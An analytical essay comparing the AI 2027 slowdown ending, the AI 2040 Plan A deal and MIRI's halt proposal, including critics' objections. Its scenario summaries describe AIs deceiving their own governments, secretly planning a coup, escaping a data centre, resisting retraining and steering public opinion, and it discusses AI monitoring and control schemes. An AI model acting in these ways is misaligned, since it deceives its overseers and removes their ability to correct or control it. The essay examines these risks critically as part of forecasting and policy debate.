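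Neither AI trusts the other, so they need a way to make the bargain binding. They design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose highest priority is to enforce it, and chips that can't run anything else. Both countries then replace their old chips at the same pace while inspectors watch. If China changed its mind when the replacement was 30 per cent complete, it would have to fight the 30 per cent of its own machines that already enforce the bargain, as well as all of America's. Cheating therefore becomes more dangerous as the replacement proceeds. This arrangement is a clever answer to the distrust that ruined the talks in December.

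The public version is a peace treaty that gives both countries nearly everything they want. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation accurately to the White House, but DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the treaty. People in both countries are delighted. The American Vice President, who was trailing badly in the presidential race in March, wins easily in November.

Around 2030, large pro-democracy protests break out in China, and the government's own AI systems sabotage its efforts to suppress them. A bloodless, drone-assisted coup follows, and then elections. The superintelligences in the US and China have been planning this for years. Similar events happen elsewhere, and most remaining conflicts end in America's favour. Countries join a world government called the United Nations but under "obvious US control". Rockets take off to settle the solar system.

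*AI 2027* doesn't make clear whether anyone in Washington ordered the coup. If the President or the committee did, the United States overthrew a government it had recently made peace with. If nobody did, two AIs brought down the government of a nuclear power on their own. Safer-4 might still count as aligned in that case, since it was doing what it thought its American masters would want, but it would be hard to argue that humans were overseeing it.

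### Does the committee give up its power?

At the end of the story, the Oversight Committee still controls the AIs. It has allowed a mostly fair election, and it doesn't interfere much in democratic politics. *AI 2027* argues in Appendix V that this can't last. AI has become so cheap that ordinary people can use it to find out who really runs their country, and they will demand that elected institutions take over. The committee will then have to surrender its power or use the AIs to end democracy, which would probably let it stay in power indefinitely.

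The committee might begin to give up power if its members disagreed about sharing it. Those in favor could warn Congress or the press about those against. Congress couldn't do much against a united committee, which would control AIs throughout the government, industry and the army. But if the committee were divided, no faction could use all the AIs against Congress, and some members would be unwilling to defend dictatorship in public. Control might then pass to Congress and eventually return to the public. Even control by Congress would be an improvement, because a larger group is more likely to include people who care about those outside it.

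The committee could also keep its power. Some members have no moral objection to doing so. Others may have broken the law on their way to the top and fear what a superintelligent investigator would discover if they lost control. The AI could offer them a plan that was almost certain to work and, like the coup in China, required no violence. They could even keep holding elections while the AI steered public opinion so that voters always wanted what the committee wanted.

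Kokotajlo and his co-authors consider both outcomes plausible and don't choose between them. They think the decisive struggle would probably have happened in 2028, so by 2030 all the members would know whether their hold on power was secure, even if nobody else did. The ending therefore leaves unclear whether the United States is still a democracy.

The story includes some discouraging developments that fall short of a coup but make it harder for the public to learn about the committee's power and demand it back. AI 2027 says it would count as subverting democracy if the committee spun a web of lies and permanently denied people access to honest superintelligent AI. By 2029, most people have a superintelligent adviser on their phones, which does its best to answer honestly "except on certain topics". The government also runs a superintelligent surveillance system, though it mostly uses it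 against real crime, and the AI is good enough at public relations to defuse much potential dissent.

A handover to Congress also wouldn't undo the bargain between the AIs, because Consensus-1 puts that bargain above any later order and resists any attempt to retrain it. If a future Congress decided that a misaligned Chinese AI shouldn't own part of outer space, its own machines would protect the AI's claim. This lock-in is deliberate, and the Americans who voted in November 2028 didn't know it was happening.

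### Which success conditions does it meet?

Humans survive in this ending, unlike in the race ending, and life is good for most people. New medicines cure many diseases, and basic income and foreign aid end poverty even in developing countries. Inequality grows enormously, but everyone has enough. In a footnote, *AI 2027* predicts that the long-run outcome would be very positive for most people compared with what they expected in 2025.

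The ending easily meets the condition of a lasting American lead. The Chinese government has fallen, the United States dominates the world government, and Safer-4 plans to fill the universe with colonies of "Americans and their allies". The United States has a decisive strategic advantage and uses it. But if the committee has kept its power, the winners are a few executives and officials, and most Americans have won only in that their rulers are American.

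The ending doesn't meet the condition of verified restraint, despite its treaty and inspectors. The October slowdown is one country's decision, and no foreign government checks it. The July 2028 treaty has very strong checks, but they confirm only that the chips run Consensus-1. The treaty ends the arms race, but nothing in the story suggests that it limits how capable AI may become, and the AI keeps improving afterwards. China's leaders don't know what Consensus-1 is for, so the inspectors are verifying compliance with terms that one party has never seen.

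The slowdown ending meets about half of the condition that a safety scenario might seem most likely to meet, an aligned superintelligence under legitimate oversight. Safer-4 is aligned, but DeepCent-2 isn't, and it survives with property of its own. It is harder to judge whether the oversight is legitimate. Voters elected the President, about half the committee are government officials, and both major parties get equal access to the AI during the campaign. The opposition candidate argues openly that Congress should control the AI. The Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow, and wins the election. A defender of the committee could say that voters heard the argument and made their choice.

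The election was fair to both candidates, but voters weren't told the most important facts. The Vice President's popularity soared because of a peace treaty whose real terms were secret. When people asked who controlled the AIs, the Vice President spoke vaguely of experts and technocrats. Since May, the public had also been using a smaller version of Safer-4 that had instructions to improve people's feelings about AI. A footnote in *AI 2027* confirms that nobody told the public about these instructions.

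Other people had still less say. Beijing agreed to a treaty, but not to the one its AI made. The Chinese people got elections after a bloodless coup against their dictatorship, but two AIs had planned the coup, and one of them was loyal to a foreign power and had discussed installing a puppet government. The rest of the world mainly looks on with worry. Russia hints at countermeasures, some European leaders call for an AI programme of their own, and people in the Middle East, Africa and South America watch themselves become irrelevant. Their countries later join the world government, but it's unclear from the story whether they could have refused or whether they can leave.

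### Luck, miracles and missing accidents

Max Harms wrote the most detailed criticism of the ending's realism, a review published by MIRI in which he complained of its miracles. He thinks the race ending is the only realistic path in the scenario and calls the slowdown "an exercise in hope". He doesn't object to such exercises and has written one himself, but he wants them clearly labeled.

Harms expects Agent-4 to resist more than it does in the scenario. It would have read *AI 2027*, so it would know that the committee might shut it down, and it would escape from its data centre as a precaution. In the discussion under the review at MIRI, one of the scenario's authors answered that escaping would be riskier than staying. Humans would react much more harshly to an AI caught trying to escape than to one that had merely lied about its research. An escaped AI would also lose OpenBrain's computers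 and fall behind its competitors. This reply is reasonable, but it only shows that Agent-4 might stay, and the slowdown ending also requires it to lose after staying.

Harms also doubts that the humans would behave so well. Political leaders are used to managing people, so they would probably ask for better supervision of Agent-4 rather than a fundamentally different kind of AI. If one country went back to an older model, its rival would overtake it, and if both paused, determined developers would move elsewhere. Harms thinks that only a global moratorium could work, but that it would be extremely hard to achieve. Harms finds the calm American election especially implausible and expects a bitter partisan struggle that could destroy any cooperation on AI.

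Harms also questions whether one company would be clearly ahead. The largest American developers seemed close together, and researchers who change jobs carry ideas between them. One of the scenario's authors conceded in the discussion that the race looked closer than the scenario had assumed, but still thought it reasonable to guess that one company would lead by a couple of months in a few years. If several companies are equally advanced, a vote by one company's committee can't slow American AI. The President would have to force all of them to stop at once, before the merger gave any of them a reason to cooperate.

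A specific scenario can be worth working out even if its details are unlikely to come true. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, one of the co-authors explained that adding detail to a scenario makes it less plausible. This applies to both the slowdown ending and the race ending, which are very specific.

The slowdown ending is more fragile than the race ending, because most changes to the race ending would still leave a misaligned AI in charge, while a change to any of six events could ruin the slowdown. The committee must vote to slow down, the researchers must solve alignment within months, and the other companies must give up their projects without resisting. Nobody on the committee can seize power too early, China can't go to war, and DeepCent-2 must prefer bargaining to fighting. If, for illustration, each of these had an independent 70 per cent chance of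 happening, the chance of all six would be 0.7 to the sixth power, or about 12 per cent. The true figure could be higher because the events are probably connected. For example, a government wise enough to slow down might also be better at avoiding a war.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors accept much of this. Appendix W of *AI 2027* says that the ending "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions" and describes it as their best guess about how humanity might muddle through with luck, rude awakenings, changes of course, an intense effort on alignment, and good people winning power struggles. Harms thinks the ending is even less realistic than they do, and that it would need more luck.

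Safer-1, a misaligned AI that humans keep under control by reading its thoughts, also loses out in this ending. Harms wondered how people who care about AI welfare would feel about this, and a co-author of the scenario replied in the discussion at MIRI that it was "pretty sad" and that Safer-1 probably deserved sympathy. The story treats Safer-1 only as a tool for making safer successors.

### From hopeful ending to catastrophe

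In Appendix W, Kokotajlo and his co-authors repeat that the ending is only a forecast. They don't endorse many of the actions in it, and they say it isn't a plan anyone should aim for. They add that many people do seem to be aiming for something like it, "most notably Anthropic and OpenAI". In a footnote to *AI 2027*, they say private conversations lead them to think that most people at the leading AI companies expect something closer to the race ending, except that the AIs turn out to be aligned without anyone having to slow down. They invite the companies to publish ten-page scenarios showing what success would look like.

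The slowdown ending of "AI 2027" describes what might happen if things went about as well as they could without anyone changing the basic strategy of racing China, merging US AI projects and hoping for the best. The President's contempt for compromise, the secret instructions and the overthrow of China's government are in the scenario because Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect powerful people to act this way even when they are lucky. A reader can object to these actions without disagreeing with the forecasters.

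The AI 2027 website presents the slowdown ending as the hopeful choice, but its tone is mixed. In its summary, AI 2027 gives the last stage of the slowdown the heading "OpenBrain Committee takeover", then adds that the committee "thankfully" uses its power in a way that is largely good for the world. The plot can fairly be described as a takeover by kind rulers, and the good outcome depends on the character of the people who happened to be on the committee.

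By 2026, people close to the project were describing its endings without the word "thankfully". Rodriguez and Cox (2026) wrote in the introduction to their interview with Kokotajlo that *AI 2027* had ended in human extinction or "an irreversible concentration of power". Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, summed up its two outcomes on Astral Codex Ten as "oligarchy or extinction", speaking only for himself. Semafor simplified further in July 2026, writing that the scenario predicted humanity would not survive and leaving out the ending in which people do.

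The plot hadn't changed, but by then readers could compare it with *AI 2040*, a recommendation from the same group. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo said it would be terrible if a few chief executives, or perhaps one president, controlled a few giant armies of AI geniuses. The merger in the slowdown ending creates one such army and puts a committee of chief executives and a president in charge of it.

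"Irreversible" is a stronger claim than Appendix V makes, because the appendix allows that the committee might hand its power to Congress. But 10 to 20 people would have to choose to do so, and nobody outside the committee could force them.

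## AI 2040: Plan A and the verified deal

The AI Futures Project didn't recommend either ending of *AI 2027*. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that ends the way the team would like. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, inspect each other's data centres, and spend about a decade learning to align AI before anyone builds superintelligence. The team recommends this course as the least bad plan it knows of.

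Thomas Larsen led the project. The AI Futures Project names five other authors, including Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who had also worked on *AI 2027*. As Alexander explains on Astral Codex Ten, the writers decided that the American government would make only good choices. Every other government behaves as they think it really would, and cheats when that benefits it. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the purpose is "scenario scrutiny". Many ambitious plans prove unworkable once someone details, year by year, what they would involve.

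Because of this rule, the story can show whether the parts of the deal fit together, but not whether a real president would adopt it. Richard Ngo, who helped improve the drafts, complained that readers can't easily tell which events the team recommends and which it included for realism. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi (2026) found that many other readers had the same difficulty.

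### What the team wants to avoid

Kokotajlo's ranked list of the dangers of building superintelligence makes the plan's success condition fairly easy to infer. Loss of control comes first, followed by concentration of power, a third world war, mass unemployment, and misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals. America's place in the race isn't on the list, although he thinks a world war could start if one country pulled far ahead of the others.

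In the story, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the winner has to choose a plan in 2029. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview by Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo describes the main alternatives to a deal:

- **Plan B:** the United States slows down a little and sabotages Chinese AI so that China can't overtake it.
- **Plan C:** the United States slows down by a few months at most, using up its lead but staying ahead of China.
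- **Plan D:** the companies race through the intelligence explosion as fast as they can.

A government might choose one of these from the start, or fall back on it after failing to reach an agreement. The team wrote a short scenario for each, and in all of them the talks fail because Washington won't let Beijing check whether the United States is complying. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* resembled a mixture of Plans B and C, since OpenBrain used up its lead while the United States attacked DeepCent's computers. The team also considered Plan S, a complete halt to creating new AI models, but thought it would be less stable than Plan A.

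### The 2029 deal

The president proposes joint regulation, and China agrees. Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat.

The two governments begin with the supply of new chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. The governments order these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and send inspectors to make sure they do.

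Existing chips are a little harder to control. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, so they are difficult to hide. Inspectors can trace many of the others through sales records. According to Alexander, the team estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of all AI chips. The governments then move these chips to licensed sites, where the other country's auditors can watch what the chips are doing.

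The monitoring equipment isn't ready yet, but Alexander thinks it could be within one or two years. 80,000 Hours estimates that the hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. While negotiators work out the detailed rules, companies stop training new models but keep serving customers with the old ones.

AI 2040 assumes that China will hide the remaining 1.5 per cent and use it to build the most dangerous military AI it can. It calculates that this would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, so inspectors don't have to find every chip, but the deal can't go on forever. Better chips and algorithms add to the time pressure, because once a university-sized computer can train a dangerous AI, inspectors won't be able to find every place where someone might be doing it.

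The estimate that a covert project would need more than a decade is one of the less certain parts of the plan. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the team says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it is still substantially uncertain. If a covert project needed only five years, a country that began cheating in 2029 could finish in about 2034, while everyone else was still working towards human-level AI.

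### Published research and a shared ceiling

After the initial stop, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba resume training under government supervision. They have to publish what happens in their training data centres, including their model designs, training methods and alignment techniques. The team calls this "total research transparency". It doesn't extend to customers' conversations or to the weights, the numbers that make up a finished model. Anyone who had the weights could run the model in secret and remove its safeguards.

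Publication is supposed to let scientists everywhere look for safety problems and let the public see what values a company is giving its AI. It is also supposed to help companies that are behind catch up, so that no single firm or government has a monopoly. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues for publication on safety grounds, because people could learn which practices are scary and stop using them.

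The rule also makes research less profitable, because a company has to share whatever it discovers. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario thinks the team overestimates this effect, since the first company to use a discovery would still have a head start. The commenter also worries that published techniques might make existing downloadable models much more dangerous. This second concern is harder to answer, because the techniques would remain available even if the deal failed and governments destroyed the data centres.

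The two countries also agree on a ceiling for the capabilities of new models and raise it at the same rate for both. Each government regulates its own companies, so there is no global regulator. The finished models are available to customers worldwide.

### The pause and the citizen's dividend

By the mid-2030s, AI is as good as the top human experts at basically every profession, but not much better. Without the deal, companies would have passed this point in about 2030. The two countries now agree to stop advancing AI capabilities completely.

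The economy keeps growing because companies keep making copies of the AIs, which work faster than people and cost less. Kokotajlo compares this to a population that doubles once or twice a year instead of growing by a couple of per cent. The economy is already growing by about 85 per cent a year in 2032 and 2033, and governments become worried enough to limit growth to roughly one doubling a year. They cap the amount of compute and the number of robots, and let companies trade permits.

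The reason for a shared limit is partly military. In Alexander's example, if the American and Chinese economies started at the same size and grew by 150 and 100 per cent a year respectively, the American economy would be about nine times the size of China's after ten years. China would then have the same reason to be afraid as if it had lost the AI race.

The American government distributes the revenue from the permits as a "citizen's dividend", which starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for the steep fall in prices. By 2036 or 2037, only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs. Kokotajlo expects people to be happy with the wealth but bewildered by the changes to their religions, politics and daily lives.

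Zvi thinks critics have their strongest case against the growth figures, but he agrees with others that slower growth wouldn't change the team's main recommendations. Slower growth would make it harder to win public support for the deal, since voters might be less patient with a pause that didn't make them rich.

The dividend also leaves part of the unemployment problem unsolved, because it replaces workers' wages but not their bargaining power. Kokotajlo fears that governments will care less about citizens who contribute nothing to the economy or the army. He relies on the other parts of Plan A to protect them, especially competition between many AI companies and public knowledge of how each company trains its models.

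### From boxed experts to aligned ones

The pause is meant to give researchers time to solve alignment with the help of the AIs they already have. But they can't assume those AIs are trustworthy, so they begin with control, which means preventing an AI from doing harm even if it tries to.

In Plan A, several AIs from other companies and countries monitor everything each AI does. Other AIs try to defeat the monitoring system, and engineers fix the weaknesses they find. The data centres have such slow connections to the outside world that stealing a model over the network would take decades, and guards search visitors for USB drives. Alexander says these measures wouldn't contain a superintelligence. Kokotajlo thinks they can work for AIs at the level of human experts, because a person can still judge whether the AIs' work is what they asked for.

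Researchers then change the training process and observe the effect on the AIs' behaviour. They have time to remove bad training data, such as coding problems that an AI can solve only by cheating. They can also keep the AIs reasoning in readable language, even if another method would be more efficient. Kokotajlo hopes this will produce AIs that are honest in a way scientists understand fairly well, though nobody can prove that they will stay honest in every situation.

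Vast numbers of these AIs then work on a more reliable solution, perhaps an entirely new kind of AI that mathematicians can prove things about. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could finish this work in a decade on their own. He thinks they might need only a few years with the help of a billion honest AIs that think a hundred times as fast as people.

Nate Soares of MIRI calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but he doubts it would work. He expects humans and AIs working together on alignment to converge on the wrong answers. The right answer might be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and he thinks people who had spent years preparing to build it would be unlikely to accept that answer.

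Plan A allows the pause to continue for as long as alignment remains unsolved. But the team's reasons for hurrying still apply. After a decade or more, a hidden project might succeed, and better hardware might make inspections useless. The pause can therefore last indefinitely only if the governments find new ways to keep the deal working.

### The handover and superintelligence

Around 2040, researchers become very confident that the AIs are aligned. Governments then give the AIs what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of the state, while humans keep the "policy layer". The American president and the Chinese leader still make everyday decisions, but an AI has the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. If someone seizes power and orders an unprovoked nuclear attack, the AI refuses.

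The handover is meant to stop humans from wrecking the arrangement, since by this stage a war or a secret project might be more dangerous than the AIs. Superintelligence requires a further step, because a method that aligns human-level AI may not work on something much smarter. In the scenario, the AIs begin an intelligence explosion soon after the handover. Alexander says this happens quickly only for the sake of the story, and he thinks that if the AIs asked for until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that time.

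Restraint is therefore a means to an end in Plan A. Larsen told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". When the writer Maxwell Tabarrok criticised the plan for recommending a pause while people worked out what to do, Larsen replied that the team wants to scale quickly to expert-level AI and pause only then. The team sees building superintelligence in 2040 as the purpose of the agreement, though someone who valued verified restraint for its own sake would see that decision as abandoning an agreement that was working.

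It is less clear whether the result is under legitimate oversight. The public has far more information than it had in *AI 2027*, and no committee controls a single giant project. But the handover fits poorly with the plan's principle of reversibility. If the AI gave back control of nuclear weapons whenever a president asked, it would be useless against a president planning a coup. If it refused, it could protect democracy from such a president, but it would take the decision away from the people normally answerable for it and could prevent a later generation from changing its mind.

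The team put its ideas about the distant future in an epilogue and a supplement on governing space. In the scenario, superintelligences help human governments settle other star systems after 2040, and an auction determines who gets how many galaxies. Alexander says the team kept this out of the main text because it might put off policymakers in Washington. The supplement also deals with preventing torture and slavery, though the commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario notes that it leaves superintelligence to work out exactly what counts as either.

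*AI 2027* also ended with a division of space, but two AIs agreed on it in secret and one of them deceived its own government. The division in *AI 2040* is much more open. An auction still favours those with the most to spend, so its fairness would depend on the distribution of wealth and power before the bidding. Alexander expects countries, companies or individuals to give their AIs different values, and the AIs to settle any conflicts through economic bargaining that humans can't follow, so people would have to trust the result without being able to check it.

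### Data centres in Canada and Mongolia

If the deal fails, the principle of reversibility requires both countries to give up the compute they have built since 2029. The team's method is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. The team chose each host because the rival could easily intervene there by force. Canada and Mongolia receive payments, jobs and a share of the new AI economy.

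If the United States discovered that China was secretly training a superintelligence, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese data centres in Canada, and China would destroy the chips there to keep the Americans from getting them. China could likewise move to seize the American data centres in Mongolia. The chips also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep running, so either government can shut down the other's chips by stopping the messages. Both countries have older chips stored safely at home, which they could use to start again.

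This resembles the sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja proposed, except that the two governments would have agreed beforehand on what they were allowed to attack. The targets are outside their owners' territory, so Kokotajlo hopes that governments could destroy them without bloodshed or a world war.

The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the threat could be used for other purposes. If China depended less on AI chips than the United States did, it could provoke the destruction of everyone's compute and come out ahead. China might also worry about an erratic American president. The red line would be as unclear as it is under MAIM, because the evidence of a dangerous AI project might be a disputed judgement by a panel of experts. A government that lost its data centres on such evidence might not believe the explanation.

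### If the deal breaks down

The most detailed criticism comes from Tom Davidson, a researcher who had commented on a draft. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he compares the new data centres to wooden structures that a city builds to study an approaching fire. If the fire gets in, the structures will make it spread much faster.

His calculation uses the team's own figures. Compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The team estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Compared with 2030, an explosion would therefore be about 25 times as fast in 2033, after two tenfold increases, and about 625 times as fast in 2040, after four. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

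The danger is worse because companies have to publish new algorithms even when governments forbid anyone to use them, so a cheater would already have banned techniques to try. More countries and companies would also be able to cheat, because the plan deliberately helps them catch up. Each might be tempted to cheat first in case another did.

The threat of destruction is supposed to remove this temptation, but Davidson doubts it would work quickly enough. If inspectors took several days to notice a violation, the intelligence explosion might already be over. The cheater could also copy the new AI to another location before losing its data centres. Having more than two powers complicates the arrangement further. If Europe put some of its data centres within American reach and others within China's, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy the ones within China's reach.

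He is most worried that a government would decide not to act. Under the logic of nuclear deterrence, if China discovered that the United States was cheating, it would leave the American data centres alone because the United States would otherwise destroy China's in return. In 2040, China has 20 per cent of the world's compute and the United States 35 per cent. If these strikes left only the stored chips, China would have 8 per cent and the United States 80 per cent, so China's attack would have greatly increased the American advantage.

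Destroying the data centres might not be enough. A country that still had its chip factories and billions of robots could soon build new data centres, so its rival would have to destroy the factories and robots too, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia persuaded the American government to loosen export controls on its chips, and he expects far more pressure against a decision like this.

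He suggests letting very reliable AIs order the destruction without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but governments would need the AIs in the 2030s, before researchers had finished learning how to make them trustworthy. During that period, the plan's own safety measures treat every AI as a possible enemy.

Davidson also offers a version of the plan in which countries stop building data centres and improve AI slowly through better software. There would be much less compute to misuse if the agreement collapsed. But hidden projects could steal software more easily than hardware, and smaller, more efficient models might reason in ways that people can't read. He leans towards trying this version first because governments could add data centres later if they needed them, but would be very reluctant to demolish ones they had already built.

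Larsen has conceded much of this point. In a supplement to *AI 2040*, he argues that building more data centres is a good idea only if covert projects are a serious concern and both the inspections and the threat of destruction are reliable. Davidson's objections mainly concern the threat of destruction, and they seem strong enough that the order in which governments act matters a great deal. Governments could test the inspections and the shutdown messages at a few sites before allowing a hundredfold expansion.

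How much this matters depends on what would happen without the deal. Davidson says that if an uncontrolled intelligence explosion were already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, speeding it up could hardly make things worse. But if the danger were only 10 per cent, a failed Plan A might be much more dangerous than no plan. He still thinks the plan's basic logic is sound and that it would reduce the overall risk of an AI takeover.

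### Who decides what is too dangerous?

Plan A explains in detail how governments would observe each other's research, but says much less about how they would settle disagreements over it. In its example, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on an AI that keeps learning after its release. This could be very valuable, but it would also undermine safety tests, which examine a model before customers use it. Chinese regulators think the research is acceptable, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain, threaten each other and shout until Xi agrees to ban the research if the United States does too.

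The Consortium, the body that brings together the countries in the deal, generally bans whatever most of its members consider unsafe, with each member's opinion weighted by its bargaining power. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that agreements are supposed to replace contests of power with rules. The World Trade Organization, for instance, has procedures for settling disputes so that the stronger country doesn't automatically win. Two governments that could cripple each other's economies would want to know what had happened before either did so. The Consortium also keeps making wise decisions, although nothing in its procedure makes them likely.

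Kokotajlo replied for the AI Futures Project that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly accept a better design. He also argued that transparency, the threat of destruction and case-by-case bargaining would be significantly better than no agreement. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he compared the deal to the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when officials who didn't trust each other were constantly in contact about a shared problem.

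The comparison shows that rivals can cooperate without a detailed rulebook. But the wartime allies had a common enemy that neither could ignore, and their partnership broke down soon after they defeated it. In the example from 2031, the two countries disagree about whether there is any danger. Negotiators could add the missing procedure, though the critic suspects that any tie-breaking rule acceptable to Washington would be unacceptable to Beijing.

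### Who could read the conversations?

Inspectors need to confirm that a data centre is serving customers and not secretly training a model. The critic says they would do this by tapping its optical cables, which would give governments physical access to the unencrypted text of almost everything people did with AI. By the 2030s, that would include most business, science and politics.

The plan caps systems that keep no record of what customers write at the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips worldwide. Up to 100 million more chips could offer a weaker, probabilistic form of this protection, and up to 100 billion would offer none. If companies built up to all these limits, the fully private systems would have about a millionth of the compute. According to the critic, the plan has elaborate measures to stop governments from cheating each other but none to stop them from breaking their promises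 to the public.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer whom Zvi quotes, accepts that the team wants to prevent authoritarianism. He still thinks its proposals violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. Zvi replies that people who don't expect superintelligence should oppose Plan A, but that those who do expect it face serious drawbacks whichever option they choose.

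Kokotajlo answers that surveillance would be even worse under Plans B, C and D, because fewer companies and countries would have the best AI and the public would know less about how they trained and used it. He also concedes that Plan A would still work fairly well if a much larger share of AI use were private, so the worst of the surveillance isn't essential to the deal. But another participant in the discussion asked why two governments would choose the version that protected privacy when they could have the same agreement without it. Voters might insist on privacy, but the deal doesn't require either government to listen to them.

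### Would anyone sign it?

The team gives reasons why China might want the deal, but there are also obstacles in North America. Kyle Corbitt, a reader Zvi quotes, can't imagine Canadian voters allowing China to build thousands of data centres, especially if they learned that the planners had chosen Canada as a soft target. Zvi thinks enough money would probably solve this. The AI companies are likely to be a bigger problem. The team expects them to oppose the deal strongly and to argue that continuing to accumulate power serves the public.

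A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement wonders why the companies would still be under private control by then. If voters feared AI and disliked the people running it, a president could take the companies over, perhaps under the Defense Production Act. In *AI 2027*, the president uses the same law to create a single American project. A takeover might make it easier to sign a deal with China, but it would defeat the plan's aim of spreading control of AI among many companies.

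Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that he regretted having almost nothing important happen in the story before the agreement with China. He now thinks the United States should start with serious regulation at home, which would be easier to achieve and would give China something to match. He was encouraged by a petition in which about 1,000 employees of AI companies said governments should be able to slow AI development and coordinate the slowdown internationally. OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed the petition.

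Zvi doesn't endorse Plan A as written, but he warns against dismissing it just because it looks politically impossible now. Few people in January 2020 would have predicted lockdowns or trillions of dollars in cash payments. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin suggests that people who disagree about AI could agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25 per cent. If enough of them appeared, the sceptics would become more open to a slowdown. Zvi likes the idea but doubts that people would keep such a promise, since they have ignored many earlier red lines.

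The team puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at only 5 to 20 per cent. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo also sees a roughly 15 per cent chance that the plan would end in total catastrophe even if governments adopted it, which he compares to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". Together, these estimates imply a chance of only about 4 to 17 per cent that the world follows something like Plan A and avoids catastrophe.

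The team is less precise about how likely the deal is to collapse. It thinks even a well-run Plan S would plausibly fall apart within a decade or so, and that a well-run Plan A would probably prevent both loss of control and extreme concentration of power. Kokotajlo recommends Plan A despite the risk because he thinks losing control of AI is more likely than not if the race continues.

Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author, says a partial or badly executed version of Plan A would still be useful, since inspections and strong transparency could achieve a lot on their own. The team's shorter list of policies includes chip tracking, whistleblower protections and limits on how much compute companies use for research. These measures seem worth having whatever happens later. A partial version would be much riskier if governments permitted the enormous expansion of compute but never agreed on how to destroy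 it.

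## A verified halt with no date for superintelligence

Plan A pauses AI at the level of top human experts and aims for superintelligence in about 2040. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at MIRI propose halting much earlier, with no date for starting again. They want governments to ban superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades.

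By this standard, a world without superintelligence in 2070 would be a success if nobody yet knew how to align it and inspectors were confident that nobody was secretly building it. The halt would also have to cover any AGI able to automate AI research, because it could set off an intelligence explosion. RAND's Corked Bottle begins with a similar treaty, but its inspections are so patchy that both powers cheat. Most of the MIRI proposal is about making the inspections work.

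Scher and colleagues are pessimistic about alignment, but they think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is enough to justify a halt, and many experts put the risk from AI at around that level. Governments already impose strict rules on nuclear power to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

### Who would have to stop

If the United States stopped alone, Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

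The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of the Executive Council that governs it. Other powerful states could join the council, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly. They expect nearly every country to join the coalition eventually, attracted by security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, or pushed by economic sanctions. A country that stayed out could face sanctions for refusing rules it had no part in writing, on the grounds that an unsafe superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone.

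### Limits on training and chips

The central rule limits how much computation can go into training a model. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The coalition must approve and monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit is low enough that no company could legally repeat the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP). People could still use already-trained models. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think a limit that is too high would be far worse than one that is too low.

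To enforce the rule, the coalition has to know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. New chips are easier to track because few companies make them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, an unmonitored cluster of 16 would reach the lower threshold in about a week but the upper one only after two years.

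Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips to tell whether the chips were training new models or running old ones. Monitoring devices inside the chips might later make most visits unnecessary. Plan A accepts that China may hide about 1.5 per cent of its own chips, because a hidden project would need more than a decade to succeed. Scher and colleagues would tolerate less hiding, because they want the halt to last longer than that. They also point out that the danger comes from the absolute number of hidden chips, which doesn't shrink when the world's total grows.

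### Limits on research

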